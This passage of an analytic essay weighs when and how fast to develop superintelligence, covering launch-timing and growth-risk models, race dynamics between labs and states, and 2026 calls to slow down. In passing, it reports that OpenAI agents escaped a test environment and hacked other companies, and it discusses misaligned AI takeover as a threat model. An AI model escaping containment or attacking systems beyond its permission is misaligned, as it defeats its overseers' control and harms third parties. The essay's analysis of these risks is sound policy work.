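This is the timing rule for existing people, except that extinction replaces individual death and no hazard remains after a successful launch. Bostrom's survey of earlier work in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a 2021 model by Binder with the same condition. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Dividing both sides of the condition above by 1 − *P* gives the same result, since *kP*/(1 − *P*) is the proportional yearly rise in the chance of a safe launch.

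With a background hazard of 0.1 percent and a 10 percent yearly cut in AI risk, *k* is about 0.105 and the launch level is 0.001/0.106, or about 0.9 percent. The table shows how this level changes under other assumptions.

| Background hazard per year | Yearly cut in AI risk | Launch when risk is at or below | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (natural hazards only) | 10% | 0.001% | 103 years |
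| 0.01% | 10% | 0.09% | 59 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 1% | 10% | 8.7% | 17 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.0% | 170 years |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.14% | 8 years |

In the 0.9 percent case, humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50 percent if it launches at once. If it launches when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent, the level that suited existing people in Bostrom's basic model, its chance of survival is about 81 percent.

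The hazard of 0.1 percent comes from the economist Nicholas Stern. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of David Thorstad's work on existential risk, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern exaggerated it at least tenfold. Ng's figure would lower the launch level to less than 0.1 percent and lengthen the wait to about sixty years. Any figure used must exclude the danger from AI, or the calculation counts that danger twice.

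Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors set a far stricter limit, a risk under 0.001 percent a century. A risk per century differs slightly from a single risk at launch, but in this model 0.001 percent is roughly the right launch level for a world whose only other dangers are natural. Anyone who accepts even Ng's estimate of the background hazard would launch at a risk almost a hundred times higher. To defend the stricter limit on grounds of survival alone, one would have to think that people can control war and engineered pathogens without superintelligence, or that safety research would progress much faster than 10 percent a year.

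The model also implies that if the background hazard never falls, humanity is certain to die out eventually, so a launch with any chance of success is better than never launching. However, people can reduce the hazard by other means, such as disarmament and better vaccines, and a lower hazard justifies a longer wait. A superintelligence might also remove only some of the danger. If a successful launch only halved the 0.1 percent hazard, the launch level would fall from 0.9 to about 0.5 percent.

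### Growing out of danger

Under that rule, the background hazard is constant, but economic growth may change it. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) argues that we may be living in a "time of perils", in which people have the technology to destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. An earlier draft (Aschenbrenner, 2019) models an economy that divides its workers and scientists between making consumer goods and improving safety. In the model, the yearly hazard rises with consumption and falls with safety spending.

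As in Jones's models, people value safety more as they get richer, so they move resources into it, even if they are impatient and care little about later generations. The hazard therefore rises at first and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the rise steeper but makes the decline start sooner, which improves humanity's chances in the long run. The draft also describes a case in which catastrophe may be unavoidable, because growth in the whole economy raises the hazard too strongly and research yields too little.

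*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), an updated version of the paper, uses a simpler model to show why speed helps. In this model, each level of technology has its own yearly hazard. If the hazard at one level were 0.2 percent, spending fifty years there would bring a total risk of about 10 percent, while crossing it in twenty-five years would bring about 5 percent. Stopping there would be the worst choice, because the danger would continue for ever. Returning to the technology of 1924 would not help much either, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

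In this model, faster development lowers the total risk only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on growing wealth to lower the hazard, and they find that wealth does so fast enough only if γ, the measure of risk aversion from Jones's models, is above 1. Under log utility, where γ is exactly 1, people keep valuing extra consumption too much to spend enough on safety, and the chance of long-run survival is zero.

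In their worked example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the hazard is now about 0.1 percent and will start falling in roughly 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain for a decade of progress, and a slightly riskier launch of superintelligence would cancel it. The leap multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011. If it came from hurrying superintelligence, and the haste raised the risk at launch from 10 to 12 percent, the chance of surviving the launch would fall from 90 to 88 percent. That is a proportional loss of about 2.2 percent, twice what the leap gained. People who accept the growth model should therefore oppose racing if they think it makes the launch even a few percentage points more dangerous.

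### Speeding up everything and speeding up AI

The growth argument is about speeding up technology in general, whereas an AI race speeds up one technology, which may then advance faster than its safeguards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which people can change how fast a dangerous technology advances, but the tools and policies that contain it improve on a fixed timetable. If the technology advances slowly enough, the total risk is limited and humanity may survive. Past a certain speed, the safeguards never catch up and catastrophe becomes certain.

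They also assume that somebody sets safety policy sensibly. In a discussion of the earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter cites Carl Shulman's objection that it treats policy as a choice by the whole world, balancing consumption against danger, when no such decision-maker exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result, and they say that their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

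Their case is weakest for transition risk, where the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. Suppose that the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to some power ζ. Going faster also shortens the time it takes to reach any given technology, so the total risk of getting there is proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1).

If ζ is 1, the total risk is the same at any speed, just as a fixed number of risky experiments are equally dangerous whether they are run over ten years or twenty. Doubling the speed doubles the total risk if ζ is 2 and cuts it by about 30 percent if ζ is one half. A race that leads developers to skip tests would push ζ above 1.

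Good policy can make fast development safer even then, because greater danger prompts stricter precautions. Such policy works best when one precaution covers many experiments. Monitoring sewage can reveal an outbreak from any laboratory in a city, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. In AI, a method for detecting deception might work on many models, while developers have to repeat thorough testing for each one.

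In the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". The newsletter post *AI acceleration* presents the research as a model of why faster may be safer, and 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) says that time itself becomes dangerous once there is any risk. But the passage 2PM quotes from the paper also says that growth can be too fast. If the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, faster growth increases transition risk, and the safest rate may be finite. Some progress is then safer than none, but this does not show whether AI is now advancing too slowly.

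### If the danger never ends

Bostrom's ten million years and Aschenbrenner's growth model both need a long, safe future on the other side of the danger. The philosopher David Thorstad asks what happens without one. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a model in which every century is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

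*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

If we can cut this century's risk by half but cannot affect later centuries, the benefit is half of *v*, whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. A higher risk makes the cut larger in percentage points but also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less to a pessimist. Removing one percentage point is worth fifty years of human existence if the risk is 2 percent a century, but only five years if it is 20 percent.

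Thorstad also considers a case in which life improves over time, which makes the contrast larger. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth almost 50,000 times *v* when the risk is 0.2 percent but only 4.5 times *v* when it is 20 percent. So people who estimate that the risk is high can't assume that reducing it has astronomical value.

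They can restore most of that value by assuming that the danger will end soon. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth ten centuries. If the dangerous period lasted ten centuries, the same cut would be worth about 1.4, because humanity would probably die out before the period ended.

Thorstad doubts that the danger is temporary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that growing wealth is an economic reason to expect it to pass, and they believe their current model avoids his criticisms of an earlier draft. Their answer works only if spending more on safety increases it enough, which is unproven for misaligned superintelligence. In the abstract of an earlier post, Thorstad (2022) limits his conclusion to arguments that do not appeal to AI, and an aligned superintelligence is what would most likely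 end the danger permanently. McAleese, for example, assumes that it could remove all further existential risks.

This weakens the case for very long delays, but it gives little support to the claim that speed makes humanity safer. If the danger is permanent, no pace of development will save us, and the best reason to hurry is to enjoy the benefits while we can. If superintelligence would end the danger, a failed launch would lose us a long future, so patience is worthwhile. Even someone who gives only a 10 percent chance that the danger is temporary should value a one-percentage-point cut in risk at about one century, twenty times its value in a permanently dangerous world.

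### Stored-up computing power

Another argument for continuing at full speed is Bostrom's worry that computing power would accumulate during a pause and make later progress more abrupt. People in the field call this a *hardware overhang*, and McAleese lists it among the factors that could increase AI risk. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, then after a four-year pause developers could train a model with sixteen times as much as before, without having built and studied models of the sizes in between.

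The objection is strongest against a pause that stops training suddenly, doesn't limit chip production and ends on a fixed date. A limit on training that rises gradually would avoid the jump, if governments could enforce it. They could also limit chip production. Even if they didn't, companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models, so less computing power would accumulate than current trends suggest. Better algorithms are harder to limit, because researchers could keep developing them on small models and apply them all at once when the pause ended.

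Progress could also be abrupt at full speed, since capabilities could jump without any stored-up hardware if AI systems begin to improve themselves. The overhang is a good reason to design a slowdown carefully, but a longer period of safety research could still be worth a somewhat more abrupt restart.

### Learning from the real systems

Bostrom advised reaching AGI quickly and then pausing, on the assumption that safety researchers learn most from the real system. McAleese supports this assumption by arguing that researchers who guess wrongly about the design of a future superintelligence may do irrelevant work. More capable models may also understand instructions better. If most useful safety work can't be done until advanced systems exist, delaying those systems delays the work as well.

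Under the timing rule, the launch level depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Suppose that research cuts the risk by 1 percent a year before the real system exists and by 50 percent a year afterwards. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, the launch level is 9 percent at the slower rate and 0.14 percent at the faster one. The more researchers can learn from the real system, the safer it should be before anyone launches it. The argument therefore supports building a system sooner only for developers who can then delay its launch.

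Whether faster development lowers the total risk also depends on how much researchers can still learn from existing models. When a new generation arrives every few months, researchers have less time to examine each one, and by the time they finish a year-long test, the model they tested may no longer be in use.

### Smaller accidents sooner

Finally, some accidents may be better early than late. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, three philosophers describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, apply the same reasoning to AI:

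1. A serious safety failure (they suggest one that kills at least 10,000 people) will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the argument seems sound but its conclusion is hard to believe, and they consider several ways to resolve it. An optimist can reject the first premise and say that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect reliability gets increasingly hard to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if protective and destructive abilities were evenly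 matched on average, a brief imbalance between very powerful systems could be disastrous.

Those replies show that safety is difficult, but not that failure is certain. A measure with a good chance of preventing the disaster altogether can be worth taking even if its failure would make the disaster worse. A second response to the argument is that some measures limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. For instance, keeping an AI system away from power grids or weapons can make a late failure less severe, in which case the second premise no longer holds.

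The second premise also counts against acceleration, although someone who favours speed might use the argument to say that developers should release systems early, while accidents are still small enough to survive. Suppose the first serious failure will come in five years at any pace. The system that fails will be 32 times as capable as today's if capability doubles every year, but less than six times as capable if it doubles every two years. If failure instead comes at a fixed level of capability, faster development brings the same accident forward and leaves less time to prepare.

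For early accidents to lower the total risk, they also have to change what people do. Cappelen and colleagues consider the objection that a minor fall may teach the climber too little, while a broken ankle would force her to reconsider. The incidents of 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to take steps to pause training, but reportedly did not stop their work on stronger models.

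## Whether a rival's progress justifies racing

A developer that thinks its own work is dangerous may still refuse to stop, because somebody else could build the same thing with less care. Samuel Marks gave this as one of the reasons why AI companies carry on, and governments say much the same about other governments. As an argument for racing, it has four premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI soon, whatever we do.
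2. Whoever builds it first will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
3. The world will be safer, or better in some other way, if we win than if they do.
4. Racing raises our chance of winning by enough to outweigh the danger it adds.

"We" can be a company or a country. Someone who accepts the first three premises still has no reason to race without the fourth.

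### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and co-developer of the growth model in the previous section, wrote the best-known version of the argument for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and he thinks the survival of the free world depends on staying ahead of China. He also wants the United States to lead by a year or two, rather than a month or two, so that it can use some months of that lead to make its systems safe. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would have it offer China a deal.

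Dario Amodei made a similar argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and deny its adversaries the same equipment. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the arrival of powerful AI a dangerous rite of passage for civilisation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he wants democracies to outpace autocracies while taking enough care to avoid catastrophe.

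American officials have been less concerned with the second half of that sentence. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to get to AGI first (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead, which a country can also keep by slowing its rival, for example by refusing to sell it chips. A lead improves safety only if someone uses the extra time to be more cautious.

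### Why competition cuts safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first AGI. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and 1, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, also between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The highest score wins, and the winner's system avoids catastrophe with probability *s*. (The full model has another setting for how much skill matters compared with haste. Here they matter equally.)

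Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe if *e* is 1, and doesn't care which team wins safely if *e* is 0.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all *n* teams choose the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount δ then faces two effects:

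- it loses δ/*n*, because it wins one time in *n* and its system is now less safe when it does;
- it gains δ × *e* × *s*, because it takes an extra share δ of the victories from its rivals, and each of these is worth *e* × *s* more to it than a rival's victory.

Teams cut safety until the loss from cutting further equals the gain, which happens when *s* = 1/(*n* × *e*). If that value is above 1, they choose full safety. Two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) choose a safety level of 50 percent. Five choose 20 percent, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless.

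Knowledge changes what the teams do. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of its capability divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)*e*, so the weak gamble and the strong can afford some care. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the best two teams matters. The leader can choose a safety level of at most its lead divided by *e*, because if it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. Working out the average chance that the winner's system is safe gives these results:

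| Teams | Value of a rival's safe victory | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nothing | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | nothing | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | half of one's own | 100% | 44% | 58% |
| 5 | half of one's own | 40% | 28% | 33% |

In every row, ignorance is the safest condition. A team that learns it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a competitor close behind has to drop some of its precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found this result surprising, since openness between rivals sounds good.

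Extra teams usually increase the risk, which is one reason some people want to merge rival projects into one. But they can reduce it when there is little enmity between teams. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity (*e*) is below one seventh, adding a third team to two makes the outcome safer, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more care.

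The model leaves out most of what governments might do, since its teams cannot make agreements and are not bound by law. In the model, knowing how close rivals are does harm, but this result does not cover inspections to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. The model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead can improve safety, but it does not justify a lagging team's rush to catch up, because closing the gap forces the leader to be less careful.

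### What racing has to gain

Some invented numbers show how much the fourth premise demands. Suppose that if we hold back, we have a 20 percent chance of reaching AGI first, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent whoever gets there. If we race, our chance of being first rises to 60 percent and the risk rises to 30 percent. Our own safe victory is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth *w*. Either course then has an expected value of

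(1 − risk) × (chance that we are first + chance that they are first × *w*).

Holding back is worth 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8*w*), and racing is worth 0.7 × (0.6 + 0.4*w*). Racing is better only if *w* is below 0.26/0.36, or about 72 percent. Someone who thinks a rival's safe victory would be three quarters as good as their own should hold back, even though racing would triple their chance of winning.

That test is hard to meet for one American company racing another. Their shareholders care which of them wins, but a safe victory by OpenAI and a safe victory by Anthropic would be worth nearly the same to almost everyone else. The company would have to show that its own system would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe, and that racing would not erase this advantage. In the example, racing does erase it, since the 30 percent already includes any benefit from a more careful winner. The argument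 is stronger between states, because a government that expects its rival to impose a lasting dictatorship may put *w* close to zero.

An agreement might do better than either course. Let *w* be 50 percent, so that holding back is worth 0.48 and racing 0.56. Suppose the two sides could agree on slower development that cuts the risk to 10 percent and gives us an outcome worth 80 percent of our own victory. If the agreement holds, it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If it breaks down and leaves us not racing, we get 0.48. Calling the chance that it holds *h*, the agreement beats the race when

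0.72*h* + 0.48(1 − *h*) > 0.56,

which means that *h* must be above one third. So a government can think an agreement will probably fail and still have good reason to try for one before racing.

The example also favors racing by assuming that our racing has no effect on how hard the rival tries. If the rival responds by racing too, we might have only a 40 percent chance of being first, with a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.42, less than the 0.48 from holding back.

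### Whether anyone would win decisively

The value of winning depends on the second premise. Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* and defined it as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. The usual reasoning is that AGI could do most human labour, including research, so whoever controlled it would soon have a far bigger economy and better technology than anyone else, and then better weapons.

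Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is less likely than it sounds. They argue that if AI progresses through a series of capability levels, no single step needs to be decisive. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. Military strength may also continue to depend on making large numbers of drones and other weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

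A big lead is also hard to keep. Competitors can train their own systems on the leading model's answers, a technique called *distillation*, or steal the model. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. A country that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

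If the US races China to build a model that Chinese spies can copy, both countries get it sooner. The risk of theft is therefore at least a reason to improve security before going faster.

An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, might give one country a decisive lead before others could catch up or intervene. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this is also when the leading country would be most likely to lose control of its systems, and that a country has no advantage to use if it does not control its AI. This is plausible, but there would still be a real chance that the leading country kept control, and a frightened government may well care more about that chance than about the average outcome.

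The argument for racing is weaker if the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Winning then brings less benefit, and losing is less dangerous because the loser keeps its nuclear weapons and can probably catch up. In the example, this raises *w*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum even say that without a decisive advantage there is no race in the proper sense, because a race needs a finishing line.

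### What racing does to the rival

Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both sides would be better off if neither raced, but whatever one side does, the other does better by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put numbers on this view and revise them as their argument proceeds. The table gives the original numbers and the first two revisions. Only the order of the numbers matters.

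| | Neither races | Only we race | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the added dangers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first revision reflects five kinds of catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 100 million people or something comparably bad. Misaligned AI might take over, or somebody might use an obedient AI to seize power. A country might start a war to prevent its rival from getting AGI. Rapid change might break one social system after another until they collapse together, or people might hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do. Better alignment research would directly remove only the risk of misaligned AI taking over. Preventing the others depends largely on laws, treaties and institutions, and a race leaves less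 time to build them.

If AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, as the argument for racing assumes, then a rival that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first. AI might also help a country find its enemy's missile submarines, or shorten the time leaders have to decide whether an attack is real. Either would weaken the nuclear deterrence that has so far kept the great powers from fighting each other.

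Racing also wastes some of the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous. The tests are of little use if the fear of falling behind keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

These two revisions make racing less attractive, but it still looks no worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, we get 3 either way, and if it races, we get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They only note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination, in which case adding to the danger could be wrong even then.

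Their case rests instead on the claim that a rival's decision to race can be influenced. A country that announces a race signals that it plans to dominate its rival, which gives the rival a reason to race too. In 2025 they did not believe a race to AGI had started, because governments were putting comparatively little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor its known investments showed it was racing for AGI. That evidence is now old for such a fast-moving field, and it would not reveal a secret programme. But the claim that China will race regardless of what America does also needs evidence.

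Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would be militarily decisive and states understand this, a race invites war between great powers. It also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its superintelligence. Even a winner that kept control could damage its own democracy, since a few people would hold so much power. They think the danger of winning puts the two countries in a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too.

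A rival's promise not to race solves a trust dilemma if we can check it, but it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where we do better by racing even if the promise is sincere. Katzke and Futerman are right that the race is a trust dilemma if the leaders on both sides share their view of the danger. A president who thinks the risk is negligible and the prize enormous is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and may draw a more cautious rival into racing too.

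### Threats as an alternative

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose that the great powers deter one another instead of racing. Under what they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, a state would have little reason to try to build superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert means and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres.

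Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in this kind of deterrence, mainly as a way to gain time. It becomes less stable as defences improve, because a country that can no longer sabotage a well-protected project can threaten it only with missiles. A government might also strike a data centre that was not training a dangerous system. And deterrence aimed at large data centres does not prevent people from finding better algorithms, which may eventually let them train dangerous systems on smaller or more scattered computers.

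### Cheating and verification

The standard objection to any proposed agreement is that the other side will cheat by signing a treaty, waiting for its rival to slow down, and carrying on in secret. Amodei wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones where feasible, but Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that he also recognises how hard it is to verify compliance.

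In the earlier example, a failed agreement left us no worse off than if we had held back. Secret cheating could leave us worse off. Suppose it made the rival certain to arrive first, with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. That outcome is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to us, so the agreement would need a better than even chance of holding to be better than racing.

Now suppose inspectors might catch the cheating early enough for us to race on the original terms, which were worth 0.56. If they caught it in time four times out of five, the agreement would need only a one in six chance of holding to be worth trying. If they always caught it in time, the agreement would be worth trying however unlikely it was to hold. Inspection can therefore be useful without being perfect, but it has to be quick, because cheating discovered after the rival has built a long lead leaves us much worse off than at the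 start.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that penalties, such as severe economic sanctions, can make cheating less attractive, though they admit that few people have proposed any strong enough for stakes like these. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War. AI is harder to inspect than missiles in at least one way, because better algorithms make its development easier to hide. Inspections are easiest to set up now if frontier training will gradually stop depending on enormous data centres.

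### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, staff at the leading AI developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The newsletter thezvi reproduces it, with 1,224 signatures, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for setting a deliberate pace, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

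Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both their companies endorsed it. By an early count, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed, so the letter is better evidence of senior researchers' views than of the workforce's. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race and that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. His colleague Geoff Penington mentioned that competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.

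Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was far too mild. He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapse, officials would close it at once, and its engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. The comparison is fair as a judgement of the danger, but a town can close its own bridge, whereas the signatories were asking for a way to stop several AI projects at the same time.

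Sam Altman had begun to say similar things. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. He repeats the argument about rivals, that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers or deprive people of its benefits. But he now says that building it too fast is reckless and that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that the OpenAI agents' attacks showed what more capable systems might do.

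His plan has three steps. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Last, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thinks even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spent it on alignment. He insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime, and supports restrictions on chips, better protection against theft and measures against distillation.

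This is Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to make time for safety work, and it works only if there is a lead. The race among American companies is also distinct from their race with China, though people often conflate the two. An agreement among the American companies, or a law that bound them all, could end the race between them without any concession from Beijing, as long as the slowdown used up less time than their lead over China. Chinese developers' progress is therefore a reason to limit how long the American companies slow down, but it does not explain why they have to race each other.

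Altman agreed the same day. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes his post saying that "we need to pace the frontier" and his promise to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do much less to prevent loss of control, since the agents that attacked other companies in July were still being tested.

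In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the danger depends on how people build it, and that this matters even more when many actors can build it. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a risk estimate as fixed. It also makes racing harder to defend, because if careful work lowers the risk, a developer weakens its claim to be the safer winner each time it hurries.

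### Washington and Beijing

The third of Amodei's steps depends on governments, and President Trump at first resisted it. When he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yet officials from the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, Roytburg reported that week in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At the summit, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. They are almost identical, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese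 text uses "AI".

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described continued disputes over AI chips and export controls.

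Trump's public position then shifted. In Shenzhen he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Back in Washington on 20 November, he told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change. But Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

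The same day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent made the slightly more specific announcement that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This could reduce the danger of accidental war, but VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the summit, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

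In the same interview, Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own advanced chips. If he is right, American developers have more time for caution than talk of a desperate race suggests. But chips are only part of the competition, and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, though new American restrictions are meant to curb this.

At home, the administration has relied on voluntary promises. On 3 December its officials met the six companies that had signed a White House accord in September, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House's statement after the meeting. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.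 They also promised a timetable for technical controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

None of these commitments limits how fast anyone may improve a model. A company or country that slowed down in December 2026 would still have had no assurance that its competitors would do the same. Reliable channels for reporting incidents and shared testing methods would be useful in an agreement that did set limits, since each side would need to recognise a dangerous system and tell the other about it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

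## Whether anyone may impose the risk without consent

An agreement between two presidents or six companies would still leave the decision to a few people, though everyone would share the danger. Bostrom and the economists ask whether the risk is worth taking, which is a separate question from who may take it on behalf of others. Even if an operation would help, a surgeon can wrong a patient by performing it after the patient has refused.

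### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks us to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Of course we say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5, and thinks three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint. The driver's odds are known, whereas nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The people at risk from the model number eight billion rather than four. The driver also asks the passengers first, while Altman had asked few if any of the people he might endanger.

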